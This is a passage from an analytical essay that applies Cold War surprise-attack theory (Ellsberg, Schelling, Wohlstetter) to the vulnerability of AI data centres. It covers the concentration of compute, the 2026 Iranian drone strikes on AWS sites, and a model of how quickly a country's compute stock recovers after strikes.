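As long as peace is better than being struck, this is the same as

q > (W − F) / (W − S)

Ellsberg called the fraction on the right the critical risk. The country is better off attacking if the probability of being struck first is higher than this fraction, and otherwise better off waiting. The table uses invented values to show how the critical risk changes. Peace normally counts as 0 and being struck first as −100.

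| Situation, from the possible attacker's side | W | F | S | Attack pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent's force is unprotected | 0 | −20 | −100 | 0.20 |
| The opponent's force is protected | 0 | −90 | −100 | 0.90 |
| Unprotected opponent, and peace has become costly | −15 | −20 | −100 | 0.06 |
| Unprotected opponent adds more exposed missiles | 0 | −20 | −150 | 0.13 |
| Unprotected opponent, but the attacker has protected his own force | 0 | −20 | −40 | 0.50 |

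The first two rows differ only in how much retaliation the attacker would suffer. He should attack an unprotected force if he thinks the chance of being attacked himself is above 20 per cent, but a protected force only if he thinks that chance is above 90 per cent.

The third row illustrates Wohlstetter's fourth premise. A lost war in Europe or a spreading revolt reduces the value of peace, so a fear of attack that seemed tolerable a month earlier may now be enough reason to strike first. If W falls below F, the attacker has reason to strike even without that fear.

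In the fourth row the defender buys more weapons and becomes less safe. Ellsberg's example was American medium-range missiles in Europe, which stood in the open and took a long time to prepare for launch. A Soviet first strike would easily destroy them, so the missiles would hardly change F. But they would do great damage if the United States struck first, so S would fall, and Soviet leaders might also raise their estimate of q. Wohlstetter had likewise warned that missiles placed close to an enemy and unable to survive its attack could look like preparation for a first strike. The United States nevertheless deployed 105 Thor and Jupiter missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, and removed them by the end of 1963.

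The last row may be the most surprising, because the defender gains when the possible attacker protects his own force. An attacker who expects his force to survive a strike has less reason to rush into an attack. RAND noted in 1956 that both sides could protect their bombers effectively, and it did not regard the Soviet ability to do so as bad for the United States.

Nobody can measure W, F or S, and governments have many options besides attacking and waiting. Ellsberg described his framework as a way to raise useful questions rather than answer them.

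A high q leads to a pre-emptive attack, which a country launches because it believes the other side is about to attack. A country launches a preventive attack when it doesn't expect an attack soon but thinks waiting will leave it worse off, for instance because its rival is arming faster. Wohlstetter gave examples of both. Fear of an American attack would be a motive for pre-emption, while losing control of Eastern Europe would be closer to a motive for prevention.

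Some Americans proposed pre-emption as an answer to SAC's vulnerability. RAND replied in 1956 that the American government could not decide on war quickly and secretly enough. A preventive war would not remove the need for protection either, since SAC would have to deter a Soviet attack while the United States prepared.

### How fear of attack can cause one

In the formula, q is given. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND for a time, asked whether two sides that both preferred peace could raise each other's q until one of them attacked. He compared them to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is.

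Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears would grow by steps between two rational players, and found the answer less simple than it seems. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980, a reprint of his 1960 book), he begins by combining a series of probabilities: that the other side wants to attack, that it thinks I want to, that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. This does not work, because each new term needs a separate guess.

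Schelling then gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, error or accident. In this model the fears either have no effect or lead both sides to attack, rather than building up gradually. In the first row of the table, both sides have a critical risk of 0.20. If each has a 10 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, both wait. If one side's chance rises to 25 per cent, the other decides to attack, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacks too. Schelling allowed that frightened people might not follow this pattern so neatly.

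In a magazine article about accidental war, Schelling (1960) explained what this meant for the design of forces. A meteor on a radar screen can start a war only if somebody decides to respond to it. That person is under terrible pressure if his bombers could be destroyed on the ground within minutes, and under much less if they can survive an attack. The other side has less reason to fear a hasty decision if it knows he can wait. Spending on warning and spending on protection may therefore buy the same ability to retaliate, but a force that depends on warning is more likely to start a war by mistake.

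Wohlstetter agreed about the danger, but saw that keeping bombers ready, scattered and on the move, while making a deliberate attack less attractive, also gives more people and machines the chance to make a mistake. He preferred the fail-safe procedure to sending bombers to their targets unless someone recalled them. If each of 500 bombers had one chance in a thousand of missing the recall (the figures are invented), there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one would fly on after a single false alarm.

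Few wars have begun this way. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. This suggests that governments usually find some reason to wait, though relying on that would be risky when the war could be nuclear.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

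The second premise depended on the future size of the Soviet force, which American intelligence badly overestimated. In the mid-1950s intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to have 500 or more heavy bombers by about 1960. Newspapers and politicians called this the bomber gap. As Zarate and Sokolski record in a note that Wohlstetter wrote around 1960, the scare led to an increase in the American B-52 programme. The Soviet heavy-bomber force never reached half the forecast size.

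Fears of a missile gap grew after Sputnik. At the end of 1957 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within about five years. Alsop still thought a surprise attack impossibly difficult in May 1958, but he changed his mind later that year and became one of the most vocal people warning of Soviet missiles. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers fell to between 10 and 25. RAND had assumed 250 missiles in its hypothetical attack for that year.

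In 1962 Blackett argued that the Soviet Union meant its missiles for retaliation. A few dozen in secret locations suited that purpose, he thought, whereas a country preparing a first strike would have built hundreds. Bad luck and technical trouble probably explain part of the low number, since the first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous and very awkward to use. But Blackett was right that the Soviet Union had not built the force it would have needed for a first strike.

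Wohlstetter did not accept that his case had depended on the missile gap. In the note of around 1960 he called the phrase "missile gap" misleading, because it compared the two sides' forces before an attack. He wrote that the trouble had begun before there were any long-range missiles and would outlast the few bad years that the word "gap" implied. This is a fair description of his views, and he had said much the same in the essay. But he also said in the note that the government was wrong to deny that there would be a "deterrence gap". No one could know whether American retaliation was in doubt without knowing how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

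The second premise was therefore more plausible for some targets than for others. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium bombers and, later, medium-range missiles that could reach the overseas bases. In the mid-1950s it also had hundreds of older bombers that could have reached parts of the United States on one-way flights, and the smallest of RAND's hypothetical 1956 raids needed only 56 aircraft. By 1961 a successful attack on SAC's bases in the United States was much less plausible. That October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could do with that strike.

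### Would Soviet leaders have taken the risk?

Even a very successful attack would have left some bombers. If it destroyed 95 per cent of a force of 1,600, and a quarter of the 80 survivors reached Soviet cities, 20 bombs would kill about two million people at the rate Wohlstetter gave for half-megaton weapons on an unsheltered city. SAC's bombs were often much larger, so the toll might have been several times that, but still below the Soviet losses of 1941 to 1945. The third premise was therefore not absurd as arithmetic. But the Soviet Union had not chosen its wartime losses in advance, so its recovery from them does not show that its leaders would choose to suffer such a catastrophe again.

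Bernard Brodie, who had worked with Wohlstetter at RAND, made this his main objection. In 1978 he wrote that he had never accepted that the balance was delicate or could become so. He thought people were inhibited from taking monumental risks and from doing things that nearly everyone finds abhorrent, and that they would need much stronger motives than Wohlstetter had described. In the formula's terms, Brodie thought F was always far below W, however many bombers the attacker expected to destroy.

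Blackett had made a different objection in 1961, that the new strategists treated war as a calculation and assumed the worst about the enemy's intentions as well as his strength. He argued that an attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying nearly everything, and that no government could be that certain about an operation it had never tried. The historian Marc Trachtenberg later made a related criticism of the whole school, that it studied how the arrangement of forces might cause a war but said surprisingly little about the political quarrels that would bring two countries to the point of fighting.

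Some of Wohlstetter's replies were already in the essay. He noted that Blackett, in his 1956 book, had doubted that a hydrogen bomb could be made small enough for an intercontinental missile, and that much of the book's optimism rested on this mistake. He also warned against confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. The defender may not know how accurate the enemy's missiles are, but the enemy knows, and can wait for a good moment to attack.

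He liked to cite Air Chief Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, who said on 3 December 1941 that Japan did not know which way to turn, and who found this reassuring. Japan attacked four days later. RAND had used the same case in 1956. American officers had decided in late November 1941 that the risks were too great for Japan, while Japanese planners had been debating whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 for or against. Japan went ahead even though most of the planners thought the odds were against it.

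Pearl Harbor is good evidence that governments sometimes accept poor odds, but weaker evidence about nuclear war. The American oil embargo had already made peace very damaging for Japan, and the United States had no weapon in 1941 that could destroy Tokyo within hours.

Allowing for the chance that surprise would fail changes the formula's result less than one might expect. Suppose the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of catching the bombers on the ground, which is worth −20 to him, and a 10 per cent chance of meeting full retaliation, at −100. The value of striking first falls to −28, and the critical risk rises only from 0.20 to 0.28. Wohlstetter was right that some uncertainty would not deter a ruler who judged by average outcomes. Blackett and Brodie doubted that any ruler would judge that way with his own capital city at stake, and they seem to have had the stronger argument on this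 point. Historians working in the Soviet archives have so far found no plan for an unprovoked surprise attack on the United States.

### American plans to strike first

Wohlstetter wrote that badly protected missiles near the enemy might suggest an intention to strike first, but that for a democracy this impression would be mistaken. SAC's commanders were less sure that it was mistaken. In March 1954, according to notes that the historian David Rosenberg published in 1981, SAC told officers from the other services that it meant to send up to 735 bombers at the Soviet Union almost at once. When someone asked how this fitted with the American policy of never striking first, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC, answered that he did not favour preventive war but thought the United States would strike first if pushed far enough into a corner.

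LeMay was blunter with Robert Sprague, a businessman who inspected SAC's readiness for a presidential committee in September 1957. Sprague later told Fred Kaplan, for *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), that hardly any bombers could have taken off in the warning time available. By his account, LeMay was not worried. LeMay said that American aircraft were watching the Soviet Union, and that if he saw its bombers gathering for an attack he would destroy them before they left the ground. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own policy.

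Official American policy rejected preventive war from 1954 but did not rule out pre-emption. The first combined American war plan, which took effect in 1961, called for using more than 3,000 nuclear weapons if all forces had time to get ready, but about half as many if only those on alert could launch. American promises to defend Western Europe also depended on using nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army invaded, and Soviet bomber bases would have been among the first targets.

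These plans help explain why SAC showed so little interest in shelters, since a force that expects to leave first needs them less. They also gave the Soviet Union a reason to put q well above zero in any serious crisis. Soviet marshals saw this, and from 1955 Soviet military writers argued that their forces must be ready to forestall an enemy who was about to attack. So each side planned to go first if it thought the other was about to, much like Schelling's householder and burglar. In his essay, Wohlstetter said little about the American part in this, although his remedy would have helped whichever side was more tempted to go first.

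By 1961 the Soviet Union was the side with a small, exposed force. During the Berlin crisis that summer, Carl Kaysen at the White House and Henry Rowen, who had co-written the original basing study and was by then at the Pentagon, examined whether a small American surprise attack could destroy that force on the ground. They found that it probably could, though a few surviving weapons might still kill millions of Americans. Several colleagues were horrified that anyone had done the calculation, and Kennedy did not act on it. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, the United States still had a large nuclear advantage and the fear of war was far greater, but again it did not attack.

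These two crises are probably the best Cold War test of the argument. The United States was much stronger than its opponent, knew roughly where the opponent's unprotected force was, and had reason to fear it. Even so, the prospect of losing even a few cities was enough to deter the United States from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vulnerable force makes attack the sensible choice, although American leaders may have been unusually cautious or lucky.

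### Did the argument feed an arms race?

RAND had advised protecting the bombers rather than increasing their number, but John Loosbrock, the editor of the Air Force Association's magazine, read the argument differently. When the magazine reprinted Wohlstetter's essay in February 1959, he introduced it as proof that the American deterrent had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". He also used it to argue against those who wanted to save money by keeping only enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities.

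In his comments on Kennedy's speeches, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter agreed that the United States needed to spend several billion dollars a year more on defence and could do so without great sacrifice. As president, Kennedy sped up the Polaris and Minuteman programmes, and the United States eventually built 41 missile submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, the kinds of weapon the argument favoured. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense who had bought most of them, said in 1967 that the United States had built more than it needed because it feared a Soviet build-up that did not come, and that the Soviet Union had then reacted to the American build-up.

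The argument tends to push weapon numbers up because its measure of a force is what would survive an attack. The right size therefore depends on how large the attack might be. If one side adds missiles, even for retaliation, the other can reasonably conclude that its own protection is no longer enough. Shelters and submarines slow this growth but do not end it.

In the mid-1970s Wohlstetter answered the charge by comparing American forecasts of Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s with the actual deployments. He found that after the missile gap the forecasts had usually been too low. American spending on strategic weapons had meanwhile fallen. The military historian Michael Howard, whom Zarate and Sokolski quote, thought Wohlstetter had demolished the idea that Soviet weapons policy was simply a response to American threats, though he also detected "a distinct whiff of burning" in the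 way Wohlstetter pursued his opponents.

The reply works well for the period it covers, but it leaves out 1955 to 1961, when the critics' case is strongest. In those years the United States overestimated Soviet forces twice and expanded its own each time. Fear of surprise attack was only one cause. The Air Force, the manufacturers and the Democratic Party all had their own reasons to want more bombers and missiles, and the surprise-attack argument gave them a respectable case for building more.

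The argument also supported arms control. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) that a country could improve its own military position by working with its enemies against surprise attack. If both sides have protected forces, each can accept limits on numbers with less fear of cheating. Wohlstetter made the same point about inspection. When both forces are small and exposed, a few hidden missiles could decide a war, and no inspector could be sure of finding them, but if both were well protected, a country would have to hide hundreds to have the same effect.

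### Concentration, protection and retaliation

The claim that a vulnerable force invites attack combines three properties that need not occur together. The first is concentration, meaning how much of the force one weapon can destroy. The second is protection, meaning anything that lets the force survive, such as shelters, hiding or escaping in time. The third is the harm the force could do to the attacker if left alone.

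A Polaris submarine concentrated 16 missiles in a single hull, but the Soviet Union could not find it at sea. The Thor missiles in Britain were spread across 20 sites in eastern England, but they had no shelters, and a Soviet attack could have destroyed them all before their crews had finished fuelling. Concentration lets an attacker destroy a force with fewer weapons, so it matters a good deal when the force is poorly protected and hardly at all when the attacker cannot hit it.

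The argument that an unprotected force invites surprise attack applies only if destroying the force would reduce the harm the attacker expects to suffer. The most dangerous target is therefore a force that could do great damage if it struck first but almost none if it struck second. Being concentrated and unprotected does not in itself give an enemy this motive. Dams and cities are both, and enemies have often attacked them, but for other reasons. It is therefore doubtful whether the argument covers data centres.

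Egypt's air force was such a target in June 1967. Its bombers could reach Israeli cities within minutes, and most of its aircraft stood in the open on a limited number of airfields. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long, so it had reasons besides fear not to wait. On the morning of 5 June Israeli aircraft attacked the airfields, and they destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft in a day, most of them on the ground. All of Wohlstetter's premises held in this case, but the weapons were conventional, and Egypt could not have destroyed Tel Aviv with the few aircraft it had left.

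Egypt then built hundreds of concrete shelters and a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles. When Israel learned on the morning of 6 October 1973 that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, its government decided not to strike first, mainly because it would need American support. Israel's air force also had much less to gain from striking first than in 1967, and it destroyed very few Egyptian aircraft on the ground in the war that followed.

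## AI data centres as fixed targets

RAND's first choice for protecting bombers was to evacuate them. Operators of an AI data centre could not move its chips at an hour's notice, so nearly all of them would still be there during an attack. They could, however, copy the model weights to another site over a network in minutes. An attacker could therefore destroy tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment without destroying the AI model that had been running on it.

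### What an attack would put at risk

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as the valuable contents of an advanced AI data centre. The site also depends on its power supply, cooling, buildings and staff. The table pairs each of these with its nearest counterpart on a bomber base. The repair times are rough estimates for a case in which only one site needs repair.

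| At an AI site | Can it leave? | Time to repair or replace | Nearest counterpart on a bomber base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | By lorry, over weeks | Months, or longer if the makers have sold out | Bombers |
| Power supply | Small generators can; large transformers hardly | Days for a cable, up to several years for a large transformer | Fuel stores |
| Cooling | No | Weeks or months for repairs, perhaps a year for a new plant | Ground equipment |
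| Buildings | No | Months for repairs, one to four years for a new site | Hangars, workshops and runways |
| Staff | Yes, within the hour | Months to hire and train | Air and ground crews |
| Training data | Yes, as a copy, over hours or days | Little if a copy exists; otherwise months, and some of it never | Maps and target folders |
| Model weights | Yes, as a copy, in minutes or hours | Almost none if a copy exists; otherwise weeks or months of training | None |

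As with the bombers, most of the money goes on the chips. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates the size and cost of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* puts the cost of a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, about the size of today's largest, at $38 billion. About $26 billion of this goes on servers and networks, and the other $12 billion on land, buildings and utilities.

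A few thousand chips are easy to move, and Brookings notes that some of Nvidia's are portable enough to smuggle, but a gigawatt data centre would be much harder to relocate. If each rack draws 125 kilowatts, the site has about 8,000 racks, most of them weighing more than a tonne. Moving them a dozen to a lorry would take nearly 700 loads. The racks would also need a new site that could run them. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and that older data centres cannot run such equipment without rebuilding. SAC had a milder form of this problem with bombers that escaped to airfields without crews, parts or fuel.

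Replacing the chips would take at least several months, roughly the time a factory needs to make and package an advanced chip. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, and in recent years customers have ordered nearly all of their output. The owner of a destroyed cluster might therefore have to wait or outbid another buyer. The new chips would be better than the old ones, so the lasting loss would be smaller than the original price suggests.

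A data centre's power supply may take longer to restore than its chips. A data centre draws electricity continuously and has generators to cover an interruption, whereas an air base stores its fuel in tanks. Manufacturers build large transformers to order and have recently quoted delivery times of two to four years for some, although power companies keep a few spares. SAC had a similar shortage of spare control surfaces.

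Cooling has no close counterpart on an air base, since a parked bomber needs none. If cooling fails in a data centre, a working chip shuts itself down within minutes, which usually prevents damage to the chip.

The best guide to how long the buildings would take to rebuild is how long a new site takes to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Rebuilding might be quicker, because the owner already has the land, permits and a grid connection, but not if the war is still going on.

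Weights are the easiest element to save. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which an ordinary data-centre link of ten gigabits per second could send elsewhere in under half an hour. A saved copy of a half-finished training run takes up several times as much space. Unlike sheltering a bomber, making extra copies of a model gives thieves more chances to steal it.

### How much compute sits in the largest sites

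Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 99 sites, which together had 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment in late 2026. The table lists the five largest. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
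| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for the AI developer Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for the AI developer OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These are outside estimates, and Epoch expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking can also change within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts.

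The five sites have about 28 per cent of the power at all 99. Epoch estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, but the figure could be from 30 to 78 per cent. If power is a fair guide to compute, the five hold about an eighth of the world total, with a range from 8 to 22 per cent. All five are in the United States, so their share of American compute must be higher, at about a sixth if the country has three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

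Five of SAC's 30 home bases would on average have held a sixth of its home-based bombers. American AI compute as a whole may therefore be only about as concentrated as SAC was. A single non-nuclear weapon would also destroy less of it. One of the 40-kiloton bombs in RAND's studies could wreck most of what stood on a base, but a drone or an ordinary missile would probably damage only one building of a data centre, and Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre.

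AI compute may be becoming more concentrated in the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 American sites held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. A year later five sites held nearly as much, though the margins of error are too wide to confirm the trend. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach nearly 2,300 megawatts by 2028.

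A single company's compute can be much more concentrated than the country's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, and Epoch AI also gives the size of each large site by date. Together these figures suggest that New Carlisle supplied about 39 per cent of Anthropic's compute, with a range of 27 to 56 per cent because Anthropic's total is uncertain. The two Colossus sites in Memphis had compute equal to about 91 per cent of what SpaceXAI used. OpenAI's compute was more spread out. Fairwater Atlanta, the largest site it used and one it shared with Microsoft, had about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI used in total. No Google site in the data had more than about 13 per cent of what Google DeepMind used.

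These shares have already changed because SpaceXAI now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic therefore depends less on New Carlisle, and an attack on Memphis would hurt several developers at once.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This concentration matters for competition policy but much less for physical attack, because each company spreads its chips over many sites.

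China's known sites are much smaller. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, or 9 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Chinese compute may therefore be harder to destroy with a few strikes, but Epoch mostly covers American sites and could be missing larger Chinese ones.

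### The strikes of 1 March 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's armed forces and senior leaders. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. On 1 March its drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain.

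AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. A region's zones lie within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough to exchange data almost instantly but far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. The UAE region had three zones.

The first data centre caught fire at about 4.30 pm local time. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon's notice, which mentioned only "objects" that had struck the building and caused sparks. Firefighters cut mains and generator power while they put out the fire. Customers also reported failures in a second UAE zone that day. Amazon at first expected recovery to take at least a day.

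One zone in Bahrain lost power. By 2 March, some services were recovering because AWS had shifted their traffic to other zones, according to Amazon's notice of that day, reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Connectivity Issues and API Error Rates* (2026). Customers who rented machines and disks in the affected zone had to wait for the power to return unless they had copies they could start elsewhere.

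Late on 2 March Amazon confirmed that drones were the cause. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes its statement that two facilities in the UAE "were directly struck", and reports that a nearby drone strike had damaged the one in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged the structures and interrupted power, and putting out fires had caused water damage in some places. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) gives the same account.

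TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* lists the main services that failed, including EC2, which rents out computers; S3, which stores files; the databases DynamoDB and RDS; and Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand. Banks, payment companies and government bodies relied on them.

The backup arrangements failed in the UAE because they allowed for the loss of only one zone, and the strikes disabled two of the three. A customer who kept a second copy in another zone could lose both copies. Customers with a copy in the third zone might still have trouble, since one zone has limited capacity to do the work of three. In Bahrain, which lost only one zone, the arrangements worked at least in part. The designers had treated failures as independent, which is reasonable for fires and broken transformers but not for attacks by an enemy who can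 choose several targets on the same day.

The Bahrain region was disrupted again later in March, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* says that Iran hit the sites in Bahrain and the UAE several times. On 30 April, two months after the first strikes, Amazon said it expected recovery to take several more months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) listed 37 services still disrupted in the UAE. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that Amazon had suspended billing for both regions and was urging customers to move elsewhere.

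In a later notice, which StatusGator reproduces, Amazon gave up on the zone of its UAE region where the first fire broke out and said it could not restore data that customers had kept only there. It was still working on the other two zones, so the third had evidently been affected too, either by a later attack or because it depended on services shared across the region. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

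The strikes of 2026 were probably the first to do serious damage to a large commercial cloud provider. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* notes that several outlets called the attack a first, but in 2022 Microsoft had reported that Russia targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its invasion. Ukraine had changed its law shortly before the war so that government data could move to the cloud, and much of it was soon abroad.

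### What Iran claimed and threatened

Amazon's statements establish that drones damaged the three sites, but not what Iran was aiming at. Iran very probably meant to hit the two data centres in the UAE, since direct hits on both in one day are hard to explain as accidents. Its intent in Bahrain is less clear. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the site there because it supported American military and intelligence operations. But Amazon described a strike nearby, and Help Net Security attributes the damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down. Iran may have aimed at the building and missed, or damaged it by chance and claimed afterwards that it was the target.

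State media later published a list of "enemy" infrastructure connected to American companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and the software company Palantir. About a month after the first strikes, Iran went further and declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They name Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle among the 18. Help Net Security adds Apple, Nvidia and Palantir, along with the manufacturers Boeing and GE.

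Vogt and Kollars also write that an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai at about this time. This is less well established than the damage to Amazon's sites, which Amazon described in detail.

Iran then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre for OpenAI, but did not attack it. The threat was the closest the war came to a large AI cluster. According to Epoch, the site had no working AI chips as of November 2025. Epoch projects that it will have about 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026, so in the spring it was probably still under construction. An attack would have delayed future computing and frightened investors, but it would have interrupted little or no AI work.

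### From cloud data centres to AI clusters

The three damaged sites were cloud data centres, and none is among the large AI sites that Epoch tracks. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* called the attack an indicator of AI's critical role in the American war against Iran. The attack is weak evidence of that role, because the known damage was to ordinary business and government computing.

The physical evidence from ordinary data centres should apply fairly well to AI ones. Both need constant power and cooling, and water ruins the electronics in either. The potential loss is greater at an AI building. Vogt and Kollars put a rack of AI chips at over 100 kilowatts and an ordinary rack at 5 to 15, and at Epoch's prices a building with 100 megawatts of AI equipment costs about $3.8 billion. Amazon counted damaged buildings but not drones or ruined servers, so the case gives no figure for how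 much one drone destroys, which the fourth of RAND's five steps would need.

Joe Dominguez, the head of the American power company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Iran's long-range drones probably cost several times $5,000, and one drone is unlikely to destroy a whole campus. But a $50,000 drone that did only $50 million of damage would still cost the owner a thousand times what the attacker had spent, whereas Wohlstetter had worried about an attacker's advantage of ten to one.

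Recovery would probably be harder for an AI cluster. Amazon's customers could move because cloud software runs on fairly standard machines, which AWS has in dozens of regions. A large training run would need another connected group of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Few such groups exist, and their owners are already using them. A developer with a saved copy of the model could resume training once it found enough chips, but finding them might take months. Inference could move sooner, but the remaining sites would have fewer chips per user.

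Cloud sites may nevertheless be better targets for a government that wants to put pressure on its enemies. Losing one stops payments and public services within minutes, and thousands of organisations notice. If a training cluster burned down, the public might notice only a later release date for the next model. An attacker who wanted to slow a rival's AI development would choose the cluster, but that does not seem to have been Iran's purpose in March.

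Vogt and Kollars think Iran wanted to punish important American companies and the local organisations that used them, and to threaten more attacks if it did not get its way. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly told Axios that Iran was showing how many ways it could make a war against it more damaging. The strikes are good evidence that a government at war will attack commercial data centres, and that a few drones can disable them for months.

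Iran's strikes on three cloud data centres in the Gulf are much weaker evidence about surprise attack. Wohlstetter's argument concerns a government still at peace, whereas Iran was already under attack. No one has shown that the bombers and missiles hitting Iran depended on those data centres. Even if the Bahrain site supported American intelligence, as Iranian state media claimed, destroying it would have done very little to disarm the United States.

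## Estimating how much compute would survive

No published study seems to work out how much AI compute would survive a plausible attack, as RAND did for bombers. The closest is a computer model of how long attacks on AI compute would delay the United States or China in developing superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). It was built to test one part of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that rival states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

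People who advise governments have begun to discuss such attacks. Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, has written about what the United States might do if China were about to develop human-level AI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he listed missile and bomb attacks as the last and most dangerous option. The attacker's gain would depend largely on how long the other country took to recover.

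### How the strike-delay model works

The calculation starts with a goal for the country under attack, either an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers or full superintelligence. Each goal corresponds to a certain amount of effective compute, a measure that counts better software as if it were extra chips. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, each chip counts as two.

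The next input is a forecast of each country's compute. The worldwide total is based on a forecast by Romeo Dean, and the division between countries and among sites is based on Epoch AI's data. Epoch has little information on China, so the author used other estimates that put China's share at 14 per cent. The model lowers this to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly cut off China's access to imported chips, smuggled chips and rented computing abroad.

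The estimate of software progress comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and increasingly to run AI systems that design and test experiments for them. Destroying chips therefore slows software progress as well as the training of new models. But each extra chip adds less to research than the one before, so losing half the chips slows progress by less than half.

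The model then removes some compute on a chosen date, recalculates the following years, and measures how much later the country reaches its goal. The author varied the share destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip factories, whether the attacks continued, and whether the government pooled the remaining compute.

### Why a damaged stock recovers quickly

In the mildest version, the attacker destroys 50 to 90 per cent of a country's compute in one round of strikes on its largest data centres. This delays the country's goal very little. The country adds more compute each year than the year before, because factories make more chips and the chips get better, so later additions soon far exceed the loss.

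A simple formula, separate from the model, shows why. Suppose the stock of compute grows by a factor g each year and an attack destroys a fraction d of it. If the stock was 1 before the attack, it would have grown to g^t after t years. If the planned additions still arrive, it grows to g^t − d instead. It is back to 1 when g^t = 1 + d, which takes

ln(1 + d) / ln(g) years.

If a country's stock of compute doubles every year, the country would return to its pre-attack level in about 7 months after losing half its compute, and in about 11 months after losing 90 per cent. The much heavier attack delays recovery by only about four more months because the country adds the same amount of new compute in both cases, and that amount keeps growing.

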